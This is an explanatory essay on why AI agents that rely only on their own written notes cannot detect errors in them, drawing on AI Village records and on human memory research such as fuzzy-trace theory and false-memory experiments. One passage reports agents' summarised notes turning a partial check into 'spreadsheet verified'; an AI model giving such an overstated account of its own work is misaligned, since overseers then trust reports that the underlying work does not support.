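# Single-trace memory in AI agents and redundant memory traces in people

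## What does a second memory trace add to a written note?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Work that takes days does not fit into one run of the program, so agents write notes for their own later use. A person who rereads an old note usually remembers something of the event as well. If a diary entry reads "paid the plumber on Tuesday" but its owner remembers a quarrel with the plumber on Thursday about the unpaid bill, the owner knows that either the entry or the memory is wrong. Many agents have no other memory of the event to compare with the note.

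Psychologists call what an event leaves behind in memory a trace. Here, a trace is any lasting change that an event leaves, in a brain or on a disk, and that can later inform a judgement about the event. A second trace is a trace of the same event that does not derive from the first and can therefore contradict it. People seem to carry several in their heads, such as a gist trace of what a conversation meant and a verbatim trace of its wording, and a written note adds another. Human memory can be a very good check on a note written at the time, even though it is unreliable, more because it does not derive from the note than because it is accurate.

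### What an agent keeps when a session ends

An agent's general knowledge, such as how to write Python or what the capital of Peru is, is stored in its model's weights, numbers that are set during training and normally do not change in use. Its current work is in the context window, the text that the model can read at one time: instructions, the task, and a growing list of the agent's actions and their results. The model uses tools to access everything else. It writes a command, a surrounding program called the harness executes it, and the result goes into the context window as text. Some tools write files, which can outlast the session. A note here means text that an agent writes in one session to read in a later one.

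An agent's context window empties when the session ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, describes the usual design as one in which the agent takes a task, reasons about it, calls tools, returns an answer and resets, losing whatever it learned along the way. Anthropic engineers similarly wrote, in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". The model's weights persist, but the session doesn't change them. If a model spends Monday working on a spreadsheet, its weights on Tuesday are the same as they were on Sunday, and the agent's only record of Monday is the text it saved.

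Some research systems are exceptions because they store something of an agent's past in its weights. Ding and colleagues describe TMEM, which writes lessons into a small add-on set of weights while the agent works, and PEAM, which turns retrieved memories into skills in similar add-on modules. But the updates don't record which event caused which change in the weights, so neither the agent nor anyone else could easily use them to establish what happened on a particular afternoon. And if the system trained on the agent's notes rather than on the raw events, the weights would only hold another copy of the notes.

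### The AI Village loop

The AI Village is a convenient example because its operators have explained how its memory works. AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, has run it since 1 April 2025. The agents each have their own computer, share a group chat, and pursue open-ended goals such as organising an event or running an online shop. The Village began with four agents. Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed its daily runs, counted 27 in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

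Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agent's model receives a prompt with three parts at every step. The first is basic information that the staff wrote about the agent's situation and tools. The second is the agent's memory, which is just text the agent wrote earlier. The third covers the latest chat messages, the agent's own recent actions, and its thoughts as it took them. The model replies with one action, such as a click or a message. A server executes the action, takes a screenshot, and puts it into a new prompt, and the cycle starts again.

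This would fill the context window within hours, so after 40 actions the agent receives a prompt to use a tool named "consolidate" and write down everything worth remembering from its current context. The agent adds the new entry to the end of its existing memory and starts a fresh session from there. (Consolidation in agents more often means rewriting logs or older notes into shorter, general lessons, but at this step the agent only appends.) Once the memory file exceeds a maximum length, the agent has to shorten it. The staff call this uncommon in a message included in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), the record of a day on which the agents worked on their own memories. The staff also try to stop the agents from cutting too much. According to a model-written summary on the same page, labeled as possibly containing errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its memory from about 13,500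 characters to about 4,000, and the system refused anything under 7,500.

Suppose an agent opens a spreadsheet of 300 rows, reads the first 20 and finds no errors. During the session, its context window contains the command it ran, the 20 rows and the thought "rows 1 to 20 look fine". It later writes the note "checked the spreadsheet, no errors". Three weeks later the memory file is too long, so the agent shortens the note to "spreadsheet verified". When it wrote the first note, it could still have checked the 20 rows in its context. By the time it shortens the note, those rows are gone, and it can only base the new wording on the old.

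Kozobarich saw the same thing in the Village itself. Within a session, agents often catch a mismatch between what they observe and what they think they did, because they can check their action logs. After enough summaries, only the conclusion remains, and the agent in the next session treats it as settled. Her examples include "I verified before reporting". One agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, said, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it."

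### When the note is the only trace

A single-trace agent is one whose only memory of its past sessions is text it wrote itself. During a session, no agent quite fits this description, because the unedited context is a second trace. The agent writes the note from the context, so it can check the note against the context and find mistakes. The note can't be used to correct the context in the same way. If the agent misread a screenshot, the misreading is in its logged thoughts and passes from there into the note, although the screenshot itself may still be there to look at again. The reset removes this second trace, and part of it is sometimes lost earlier, because many agents compact their context during a long task by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the harness then removes the older messages from the context window, and they can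 be recovered only if the system has stored them.

So an agent is single-trace when its weights stay fixed, its context is gone, and it cannot open the trajectory, the unedited log of its actions and observations in a run. An agent that can open its full logs is not single-trace, and Anthropic's hosted agents are designed to have this access. A log outside the context window keeps every event in order, and the model can request part of it, such as the few events just before a certain moment. Whether agents use such a log well is a separate question.

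Strictly speaking, the Village agents are not single-trace either. Binksmith describes a search tool that lets them ask a question about a range of dates, which another AI answers after reading the full chat transcript from those days. The tool helps only if an agent suspects that something is missing, and an agent that never uses it is, for most purposes, no better off than one without a second trace. Binksmith mentions agents that drop from their notes the fact that they have a Twitter account, and then never tweet again. Kozobarich found that the searchable history had not become part of the Village's practical memory.

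The description also fits some events better than others. An agent that sent an email can check the outbox, and one that wrote code can read the code. These records are not the agent's memories, but they can contradict a note, and they belong with the other outside checks, such as the general knowledge in the weights. Other events leave no outside record. Looking something over and finding it in order changes no file, and neither does deciding against a plan or having a reason to choose one supplier over another. The agent's note is likely to be the only trace of such an event, as with the note "I verified before reporting."

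### Noticing an error and knowing which trace is wrong

A second trace can help with detection (noticing that two traces disagree) and arbitration (deciding which one is right). The owner of the diary with the plumber's bill has detected a disagreement but not yet resolved it. The entry may be false, or the quarrel may have been about last year's bill. Sailors had a rule to go to sea with one chronometer or three, but never two, because a navigator whose two clocks differ can't tell which is wrong.

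When an agent has two conflicting memory traces, the retrieval system can determine which one it uses, even if nobody decided that it should. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence merely because the retrieval system ranks it higher. The agent then relies on the worse trace even though it has stored both.

A second trace can reveal an error in the first only if the two are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. Copying destroys this independence most thoroughly. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who checks a memory against a timetable that exists only in the imagination, and objects that justification has to appeal to "something independent". *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* summarises his comparison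 of this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. An agent's memory file can accumulate copies in the same way. On Monday the agent writes "submitted the form"; on Tuesday it reads this and adds "form submitted Monday, awaiting reply"; on Friday it writes "still no reply to Monday's form". If the upload failed on Monday, the file now contains three entries that agree with each other but count as only one trace, because the later two rely on the first.

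A note and a memory may not be independent even if neither was copied from the other. A person who mishears a name at a party writes down the wrong name and also remembers it. Comparing the note with the memory won't reveal the error, because both come from the same mishearing. A second trace can reveal only errors that arose after the two traces became separate.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. All the numbers in the example are illustrative; nobody measured them.

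Suppose a note is wrong 5% of the time, and a person compares it with an independent memory of the same event. The memory is wrong 20% of the time. When both are wrong, they contain the same error in only 10% of cases. Suppose also, generously, that the person notices every disagreement.

Without the memory, every wrong note goes undetected, so the undetected error rate is 5%. With it, an error goes undetected only if the note and the memory are both wrong and happen to match. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%. The memory therefore cuts undetected errors by a factor of fifty, even though it is wrong four times as often as the note.

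The drawback of a second trace is that it raises many false alarms. The two traces disagree when the note is right and the memory wrong (0.95 × 0.20 = 19%), when the note is wrong and the memory right (0.05 × 0.80 = 4%), and when both are wrong in different ways (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.9%). Together these make up 23.9% of all cases, and the note is wrong in only about a fifth of them (4.9 of the 23.9 points). A reader who notices a conflict and knows nothing else should therefore keep trusting the note.

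A reader who always sides with the note when it conflicts with the memory still ends up with 5% errors, so detecting the conflict doesn't by itself make the reader's beliefs more accurate. Always siding with the memory would be worse, at 20%.

Still, the sailors' rule somewhat undervalues the second clock, because disagreements between memory and note show where errors are more likely. Of 1,000 notes, 50 are wrong, and 49 of those are among the 239 disputed ones. A reader who can check the disputed notes another way, such as by phoning the plumber, finds 49 errors in 239 calls. The same number of calls about randomly chosen notes would find about 12. A reader who can't check them still benefits by acting only on the other 761 notes, of which one is wrong.

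If the memory copies the note in 60% of cases, as when someone remembers an evening mainly from having reread the diary entry, every wrong note it copies goes undetected. These cases contribute 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. In the other 40%, the memory is independent as before, which adds 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.04%. The total rate of undetected errors is therefore back up to about 3%.

| Out of 1,000 notes (illustrative) | Independent memory | Memory that copies the note 60% of the time |
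|---|---|---|
| Note and memory both right | 760 | 874 |
| Note right, memory wrong | 190 | 76 |
| Note wrong, memory right | 40 | 16 |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 9 | 3.6 |
| Both wrong, in the same way (undetected) | 1 | 30.4 |

The copying memory is a worse check on the note than the independent one, leaving about thirty times as many errors undetected. Its owner would still have good reason to feel confident in it, because it is wrong in 11% of cases instead of 20% and contradicts the note less than half as often. An independent memory would be a better check even if it were wrong half the time. Undetected errors would then occur in only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.50 × 0.10), though the reader would face a conflict in more than half of all cases.

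If the memory copies the note in a share r of cases, the rate of undetected errors is r × 0.05 + (1 − r) × 0.001. Copying in just 2% of cases roughly doubles that rate compared with no copying. Improving the independent part can't bring the rate below the first term. With 60% copying, even a memory that was otherwise perfect would leave undetected errors in 3% of cases.

In this example, a single-trace agent is in the same position as the reader without a memory. 5% of its notes are wrong, and it has no second trace to disagree with them, so it can't tell the 50 wrong notes from the 950 right ones. Rereading the file more carefully or more often doesn't help, because the agent sees the same text each time.

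### How often two models make the same mistake

The example's 10% chance that two wrong traces match is somewhat questionable because it assumes that their errors have little in common. An obvious way to give an agent a second opinion is to ask another language model, and researchers have measured how often different models' errors coincide.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the match rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company matched more often. More accurate models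 also matched more often, even across companies, so choosing better models may not make their errors more independent. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

With 60% in place of 10%, undetected errors in the example rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. That is still far below 5%. But the example also assumes that the memory is no more likely to fail on an event where the note failed, and this is optimistic, since a confusing event is confusing for everyone. If the memory were wrong in half of the cases in which the note was wrong, the figure would be 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 1.5%. (These are again illustrative, and examination questions are some distance from memories of events. The direction of the effect seems safe enough.)

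In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 newer models on ten sets of questions and found the same tendency. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong, then corrected for chance, so that 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce. Overlap was about the same for pairs whose free-text answers differed most in meaning (0.139) as for pairs whose answers differed least (0.141). It varied more with a distance based on text compression. A compression program shortens two texts together more effectively when they share patterns, so its results, corrected for letter frequencies, can measure how differently two models write. Overlap fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant, which is roughly half but still above chance.

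A second model chosen because it reaches different conclusions in conversation may still fail on the same questions as the first. Tieman and Markou write that an extra reviewer with the same weaknesses adds "nominal redundancy". They suggest comparing whole configurations, including memory and instructions, and not just the models. Memory is the decisive part of that comparison when the question is about an agent's own past. If the second model knows about last Monday only from the first agent's memory file, it has no independent record of that day, however different the two models are.

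### Adding a third trace

With three traces, the reader can settle a conflict by going with the majority, without a phone call. Suppose the yes-or-no question is whether the agent sent the invoice, and each trace is independently wrong 5% of the time (again an illustrative figure). Two such traces would conflict in 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and since both are equally reliable, the reader might as well toss a coin. With a third trace, the majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single trace.

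Majority voting does need traces of similar quality. If the note, which is wrong 5% of the time, is combined with two independent memories that are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong in 5.6% of cases, slightly more often than the note alone. When both memories contradict the note, the note is still more likely to be right, by about 54% to 46%, so a sensible reader would trust it over both of them. A simple majority works for chronometers of the same make, but to weigh a careful record against a couple of hazy recollections, the reader has to know roughly how reliable each one is, and the traces don't contain that information.

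The majority vote also requires all three traces to be independent. If two are copies of each other, they decide every vote, and the error rate is 5% again. The memory file with three entries about Monday's form is worse still, because all three entries come from the same note.

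## What separate traces does a person keep of one event?

After a first driving lesson, a learner may remember that the car stalled at a roundabout, that the instructor said "gently, gently", and that the car smelled of pine air freshener. The learner will also find the clutch a little more easily at the second lesson, even without remembering anything about the first. Psychologists attribute such memories to separate traces when they find people or circumstances in which one memory is lost while another remains.

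### Meaning and wording

The distinction between gist and verbatim traces comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna introduced in the 1990s. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* (Liu and Brainerd, 2026) gives the example of a person who has read the words "pine", "oak" and "willow". The gist trace holds their meaning, roughly that they named a few trees. The verbatim trace holds the words themselves, including surface features such as spelling, font and colour. If someone later asks whether "maple" was one of the words, the gist trace makes it seem likely, but the verbatim trace can rule it out.

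According to the theory, people store the verbatim and gist traces in parallel, rather than deriving the gist from the verbatim trace as an agent derives a note from its context window. The two traces can therefore contradict each other. Experiments on perception give some support to parallel storage. Ankrum and Palmer flashed familiar words for a tenth of a second, and people could identify a word such as "apple" more reliably than they could say whether it contained an L.

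The theory also predicts that verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner than gist traces. In *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this. Across three experiments, they played two very short stories to 232 people. In one story, a father and son ride a bicycle downhill, the brakes fail, and they hit a tree. The researchers scored memory for main events, such as the crash, separately from memory for details, such as the father trying to brake with his shoes. Over a month, people forgot the details faster than the main events, whether or not they had retold the stories in between.

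But a detail in this experiment isn't quite a verbatim trace, because a listener can remember the meaning of "He braked with his shoes" without remembering any of the words. The result fits fuzzy-trace theory and trace transformation theory equally well. In trace transformation theory, which Sacripante and colleagues also discuss, a single detailed memory gradually loses its details and keeps its gist.

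To separate the two traces for the same item, researchers estimate them from patterns of answers. In a test by Stahl and Klauer, people label each item as old, as new but similar to an old one, or as new and unrelated. Their model assumes that someone who retrieves the verbatim trace of an old item calls it old. Someone who retrieves only the gist knows that the item is either old or similar, and has to guess which. Someone who retrieves neither guesses the whole answer. The probability of calling an old item old is therefore

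V + (1 − V) × G × a + (1 − V) × (1 − G) × b × a

where V is the chance of retrieving the verbatim trace, G is the chance of retrieving the gist when that fails, b is the chance of guessing that an item isn't unrelated, and a is the chance of guessing "old" over "similar". Liu and Brainerd refitted data from a set of picture experiments by Greene and colleagues. In the first of these, for pictures that people had studied in pairs, V was 0.26 and G was 0.59. So people retrieved the verbatim trace of 26% of the old pictures, only the gist of another 44% (0.74 × 0.59), and neither for the remaining 30%.

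### The word-list task

Psychologists' standard example of a misleading gist is a task that James Deese devised in 1959. He read 50 students lists of 12 words, all associated with a word he left out. For example, many people who hear "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream" recall "sleep". For some lists, the students recalled the missing word, now usually called the critical lure, 44% of the time.

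Few researchers took an interest in the task until Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995. Students in their first experiment recalled the lure 40% of the time. In the second, which used lists of 15 words, students also said whether they could mentally relive hearing each word they recognised or only knew that it had been on the list. They accepted 81% of the lures, about the same rate as for words they had heard. They claimed to relive hearing 58% of all the lures, or more than two-thirds of those they accepted. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites the 81% and 58% figures as typical.

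A person who checked an accurate copy of the list against such a memory would wrongly find an error. The false memories also last. Coburn, Dogra and colleagues (2021), in *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, reviewed 40 articles that tested people's memory for the same lists at least twice. Memory for the studied words declined fairly consistently. Memory for the lures stayed level in some experiments and rose or fell in others, but on the whole it lasted longer. In one experiment, recall of studied words fell over three weeks, while recall of lures and people's confidence in them stayed the same. In another, people still recalled lures more often than studied words after two months.

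According to fuzzy-trace theory, this error occurs because people remember the gist after they have forgotten the wording that could have corrected it. The main rival explanation is that "bed" and "tired" activate "sleep" in a network of associated words as the person hears them. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (2021) notes in support that the strength of these associations is the best predictor of false recall. Coburn and colleagues add that the error can appear within three or four seconds, when people should still remember the wording well.

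A person who thinks of "sleep" while listening to the list may also later mistake the thought for a word they heard. Lindsay and Johnson (2000), in *False memories and the source monitoring framework*, defend a similar account, in which people have to work out where each memory came from. Reyna (2000), in *Fuzzy-trace theory and source monitoring*, objects that the account is too flexible to refute, because its defenders say that similarity between sources can increase false memories, decrease them or make no difference.

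### Sights, sounds and setting

Liu and Brainerd define a verbatim trace as including the context in which an item appeared. Other researchers treat memory for context as a separate trace. Obidziński and Nieznański (2022), in *Context and target recollection for words and pictures in young adults*, describe a theory that separates recollecting a word from recollecting its context, such as the colour of its letters or the sounds in the room. They point out that people sometimes recollect the context without the item, which is hard to explain if a single act of recollection retrieves both.

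In *The Two Recollections*, Brainerd, Gomes and Moran use evidence from false memories to argue for the same separation. Some experimental changes that improve recollection make false memories rarer, and others make them more common. This is hard to explain if recollection is one process, but it makes sense if recollecting the item itself suppresses false memories and recollecting its context encourages them. Suppose people hear a list of words that includes "bed" and "dream" but not "sleep". Someone who clearly remembers hearing "bed" and "dream" has a reason to doubt "sleep", while someone who remembers the hum of the projector and the voice that read the list can easily imagine hearing "sleep" in that voice too.

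Vivid sensory detail is therefore a questionable way to check whether a memory is correct. A person can remember the room accurately, and that detail can still make a false memory of what was said there seem more credible.

### Skills without recollection

The clearest evidence that these traces are separate comes from Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, a surgeon treated Molaison's epilepsy by removing part of the inner temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards, Molaison formed almost no lasting conscious memories of new events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days of practice, he made fewer errors and kept his improvement from one day to the next, but he did not remember having done the task before.

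In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported a similar result for reading. They had people with amnesia read mirror-reversed words over several days. The patients learned the skill about as fast as people without amnesia and still had it about three months later, although they remembered the words and the sessions poorly. The people without amnesia did better than the patients on repeated words because they could also remember those words.

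Procedural memory, then, can exist without conscious recall of the learning. (Some dissociations in amnesia may not need a separate store. In computer simulations, a single memory system that records each item poorly can fail to recognise patterns and still sort them into categories. It's less obvious how poor recording would leave someone with a normal skill and no memory of the practice.)

Molaison's skill at drawing the star was evidence against his belief that he was drawing it for the first time, since beginners don't draw it that well. A procedural trace is evidence only of whether someone has practised. It doesn't contain the date of the practice, who was there, or whether the car stalled at a roundabout. It also preserves wrong movements as readily as right ones, which is one reason therapists who teach people with amnesia try to keep them from making mistakes.

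### A new trace at every encounter

"Multiple trace theory" is the name of two different proposals. In the older one, which Douglas Hintzman developed, each encounter with something leaves its own trace instead of strengthening an existing one. He and Richard Block tested this in 1971 by showing people words that appeared different numbers of times in two lists, then asking how often each word had appeared in each. People could keep the two counts largely separate. That would be difficult if repetition only strengthened a single trace, because the trace's strength would reflect the total.

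Hintzman later built the idea into a computer model, MINERVA 2. As *Mathematical modeling of human memory* summarises it, a reminder activates all the traces at once, each according to how similar it is to the reminder, and the sum of their responses comes back to mind.

Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed the newer theory in 1997. They suggested that recalling an event creates another trace of it, so a memory recalled often has many traces in the hippocampus. This would help explain why old memories can survive partial damage there.

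But a trace left by a recollection derives from that recollection, so it can repeat the recollection's errors. Suppose the learner correctly recalls stalling at the roundabout the first time, but places the stall on a hill the next eight times. If each recollection leaves a trace, eight traces now contain the hill and two contain the roundabout, counting the original. If retrieval also adds up the traces, as in MINERVA 2, and all ten match the reminder equally well, the hill outweighs the roundabout by eight to two. The original trace may still exist, but it has little effect on what the learner recalls. The learner may feel very sure of the hill, as an agent might be of its three entries about Monday's form.

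Recalling something often helps people remember it. Sacripante and colleagues found that retelling the stories improved memory after a month for both main events and details. But recall can also preserve errors. In one word-list experiment that Coburn and colleagues describe, people took three recall tests in a single session without hearing the lists again. They recalled more and more lures but no more of the studied words. In a follow-up, people studied the lists three times as well as taking more tests, and they then recalled studied words more often than lures. Going back to the source adds a trace that doesn't depend on the previous recollection, which another act of recall may only copy.

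### Two traces or two features of one?

Psychologists disagree about whether gist and verbatim memory are separate traces. A single trace with many features could behave in much the same way if the features for wording faded before those for meaning.

Some of the best evidence for separate traces comes from Liu and Brainerd, who compared 176 experimental conditions from 26 articles that had used the three-label test. Estimates of gist and verbatim memory for old items were almost uncorrelated across these conditions (−0.08). If the two were one thing, conditions that were good for one should have been good for the other. The gist estimates for old and similar items, by contrast, correlated at 0.71. An earlier analysis of 478 data sets from a longer version of the test also separated gist from verbatim memory.

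The pattern was less consistent when Liu and Brainerd looked at individual participants in two of the data sets. They checked how often measures of the same kind grouped together across thousands of statistically plausible solutions. In one data set, the gist measures grouped together in 82% of solutions and the verbatim measures in 38%. In the other, the gist measures did so in 40% and the verbatim measures in 66%. Liu and Brainerd think the difference may arise because the similar items resembled the old ones in meaning in one experiment and in spelling in the other. The statistical model assigns separate numbers to the two kinds of retrieval from the start, so a good fit alone can't show that the brain stores verbatim and gist memories separately.

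In *False memory for orthographically versus semantically similar words in adolescents with dyslexia*, Obidziński and Nieznański (2017) compared 33 students who had dyslexia with 38 who had no learning difficulties. When shown new words similar in meaning to ones they had studied, the students with dyslexia retrieved verbatim traces less often and gist traces more often than the other students did. A trace that was weaker overall wouldn't produce both differences.

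A trace with many features might, though, and it can certainly produce false memories. In MINERVA 2, each trace's response is the cube of its similarity to the reminder, and the responses are added together. As an illustration, suppose a list of 15 words includes "bed" but not "sleep". If "bed" has a similarity of 1 (identical) to its own trace and 0.3 to each of the other 14, its total is 1 + 14 × 0.3³ = 1.38. If "sleep" has a similarity of 0.45 to all 15 traces, its total is 15 × 0.45³ = 1.37. "Sleep" is then almost as familiar as a word that was on the list, without any separate gist trace. According to *An embedded computational framework of memory* (2025), versions of the model with realistic representations of word meaning reproduce false recognition of words, sentences and metaphors.

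Aust (2020) argues in *Exemplars as a least-committed alternative to dual-representations in learning and memory* that records of individual experiences can account for many findings that other researchers read as evidence of two kinds of trace. Experiments with made-up words also favour matching by similarity. *False memories from nowhere* (2025) reports that people falsely recognise made-up words that resemble ones they have studied, even though these words are not in anyone's network of associations.

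A lack of correlation between two memory tasks can wrongly suggest that they depend on separate processes. In 2008, Ballou and Sommers gave the same people lists of words related in meaning and lists of words similar in form. People who correctly recognised many words in one task also did so in the other, but their false recognitions in the two tasks were almost unrelated, so Ballou and Sommers concluded that the tasks were independent. In *A global matching model of choice and response times*, Osth, Zhang and Williams simulated both tasks with a single process, in which people differ in how much weight they give to meaning over form. As these differences grew, the correlation for false recognition fell from 0.94 to 0.55 in one set of simulations, while the correlation for correct recognition stayed above 0.9. Osth and colleagues then tested people with five times as many lures (unstudied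 words that resemble the studied ones) as Ballou and Sommers had used, and false recognitions in the two tasks correlated at 0.73 in one experiment.

The evidence from forgetting is also mixed. In *Effects of memory cue and interest in remembering and forgetting* (2023), people scored 0.82 for gist and 0.62 for details after ten minutes, but once the analysis accounted for this initial difference, they forgot details no faster than gist. Reminders about the gist slowed the forgetting of gist, and reminders about details slowed the forgetting of details, but both effects only just reached statistical significance.

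So people can remember the meaning of something but forget its wording, but the experiments don't settle whether they store the two separately. If Hintzman was right, a person who experienced something once has a single trace of it. They could still reject "maple" by recalling "oak", because the wording may be intact in that trace. But if the trace was faulty from the start, they would have no other trace to correct it with.

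### Errors that enter every trace

When fuzzy-trace theorists call the two traces independent, they mean that people can store and retrieve one without the other. Errors in the two traces could still be correlated. The near-zero correlation in Liu and Brainerd's analysis is across experimental conditions, so it doesn't show whether someone who misremembers the meaning of a particular conversation is also likely to misremember its wording.

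All of a person's traces of an event begin with the same perception, so they are likely to share its errors and omissions. If a learner driver mistakes a stall for an engine fault, the gist trace is of a breakdown, and the memory of the shudder and the silence seems to confirm it. If the learner was looking in the mirror when a cyclist passed, the cyclist is missing from every trace.

Attention also affects several traces together. Sacripante and colleagues cite an experiment in which emotional arousal improved memory for both the central and the peripheral parts of a story. In the picture experiments that Liu and Brainerd reanalysed, people studied pictures in blocks of two or six. Estimates of both verbatim and gist memory for old pictures were lower with blocks of six in two of the three experiments. In the first, verbatim memory fell from 0.26 to 0.15 and gist memory from 0.59 to 0.36.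 Sacripante and colleagues also describe an experiment that tested memory for the person, place and object in an event. Over a week, people tended to keep or lose all three together. An event that leaves a poor trace of one kind may therefore leave poor traces of other kinds too, and a missing trace can't contradict the ones that remain.

Expectations can shape traces during an event and long afterwards. In the 1930s, Frederic Bartlett reported that British students who repeatedly retold a Native American folktale made it more and more like a British story, although later researchers had trouble replicating his results. The word lists offer firmer evidence. A list about beds and dreams leads people to expect "sleep", and many then seem to remember hearing it. Fuzzy-trace theorists call this phantom recollection and explain it as a gist so strong that it feels like a memory of the word. The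 person appears to have two traces that agree, but the gist produced the apparent memory of hearing the word.

Procedural memory is probably the least exposed to this, since Molaison's skill improved without any conscious memory that could have distorted it. It also holds the least information about what happened. A diary entry from the evening of the driving lesson is more informative, but the cyclist is missing from that too, though a friend in the back seat might have seen him.

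## How do people use one memory to reject another?

Suppose a friend in the back seat during a driving lesson later says that the instructor shouted. The learner may object, "No, she said 'gently, gently'." A learner who can't recall the instructor's words may still object, because shouting would have been memorable. A learner who is only half listening to the friend may say nothing, and later remember the instructor shouting. Psychologists have studied each of these reactions, mostly in separate experiments, and found that they rely on different information in memory and fail in different ways.

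### Recalling what was there instead

Fuzzy-trace theorists call it recollection rejection when people reject a false item by recalling the true one. Someone who has read "pine", "oak" and "willow" finds the word "maple" familiar, but it may also bring back verbatim traces of the words on the list. The person then notices that "maple" differs from those words and answers no.

*Two types of recollection-based monitoring in younger and older adults* (Gallo, Bell and colleagues, 2006) describes a routine called recall-to-reject, in which people recall something logically inconsistent with a new item. To reject "maple" this way, they have to recall all the trees on the list and know that there were no others, because a list that contains "oak" can also contain "maple". It's often easier to rule something out in daily life. For example, someone who remembers that a meeting was on Wednesday knows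 that it wasn't on Tuesday.

A person may have the right verbatim trace and still not retrieve it. Liu and Brainerd describe two experiments with Stahl and Klauer's three-label test in which a similar word, such as "couch", came either immediately after its studied counterpart, "sofa", or before it. The estimated chance of recollection rejection was 0.72 when "sofa" came first and 0.05 when "couch" did in one experiment, and 0.73 and 0.33 in the other. Some of this benefit may come from the test itself, since a person who has just judged "sofa" has a fresh memory of it, but a similar word was still often a poor reminder of the studied word.

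### Measuring recollection rejection

A yes-or-no test can't show why someone rejected "maple". They may have recalled "oak", or "maple" may not have felt familiar. In 1999, Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin introduced a method called conjoint recognition to tell these possibilities apart. Three groups study the same material and take the same test, but one group has to accept only old items, another has to accept only new items that are similar to old ones, and the third has to accept both kinds.

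The model assumes that a similar item has one of four effects:

- With probability R, it brings back the verbatim trace of an old item, so the person knows that it is similar but new.
- If that fails, then with probability P it produces a phantom recollection, and the person seems to remember studying it.
- If that fails too, then with probability S it merely feels familiar, and the person accepts it under any instruction.
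- Otherwise the person guesses, and says yes with a probability b that depends on the instruction.

Old items work similarly. With probability I, an old item brings back its own verbatim trace. If it doesn't, then with probability E it brings back the trace of a different old item, and the person wrongly concludes that the item being tested is new. If neither trace comes back, the tested item feels familiar with probability T, and otherwise the person guesses.

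To keep the equations short, let F = (1 − R)(1 − P)S be the chance that a similar item merely feels familiar and N = (1 − R)(1 − P)(1 − S) the chance that the person has to guess. For old items, let F′ = (1 − I)(1 − E)T and N′ = (1 − I)(1 − E)(1 − T). The probability of accepting an item is then:

| The group has to accept | Similar item | Old item | Unrelated item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only old items | (1 − R)P + F + N × b₁ | I + F′ + N′ × b₁ | b₁ |
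| Only similar items | R + F + N × b₂ | (1 − I)E + F′ + N′ × b₂ | b₂ |
| Old and similar items | R + (1 − R)P + F + N × b₃ | I + (1 − I)E + F′ + N′ × b₃ | b₃ |

Suppose that R is 0.4, P is 0.3, S is 0.5 and all three guessing rates are 0.1. The group that accepts only old items then accepts 41.1% of the similar ones, the group that accepts only similar items accepts 63.1%, and the group that accepts both accepts 81.1%. A researcher can calculate R and P from these percentages. When the guessing rates are equal, the third figure minus the first is R (0.811 − 0.411 = 0.4). The third minus the second is (1 − R)P, or 0.18, and dividing by 1 − R, or 0.6, gives a P of 0.3. When the guessing rates are unequal, the researcher estimates them from the unrelated items. The method estimates nine parameters from nine proportions, so researchers usually set b₂ equal to b₃, which leaves one proportion to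 test whether the model fits.

The three-label test by Stahl and Klauer needs only one group of participants, but it produces just six independent proportions. Its model has six parameters: the chances of verbatim and gist retrieval for old items, the same two for similar items, and the guessing rates a and b. The probability that someone correctly labels a similar item as similar is

V + (1 − V) × G × (1 − a) + (1 − V) × (1 − G) × b × (1 − a)

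where V is now the chance of recollection rejection and G is the chance that a similar item retrieves the gist when recollection rejection fails. This leaves no room for phantom recollection. To measure it, researchers have to collect extra judgements or drop another parameter, and several have set V to zero, which amounts to assuming that recollection rejection doesn't happen.

Liu and Brainerd tested whether the estimates for meaning and wording were correlated, and also whether each changed with the conditions that should affect it. The estimates mostly did change as expected. When lists had a stronger common theme, gist retrieval for similar items averaged 0.67, compared with 0.22 when the theme was weaker, while verbatim retrieval for old items barely changed (0.65 and 0.64). Verbatim retrieval for old items rose from 0.26 to 0.59 when people had more time to study each item.

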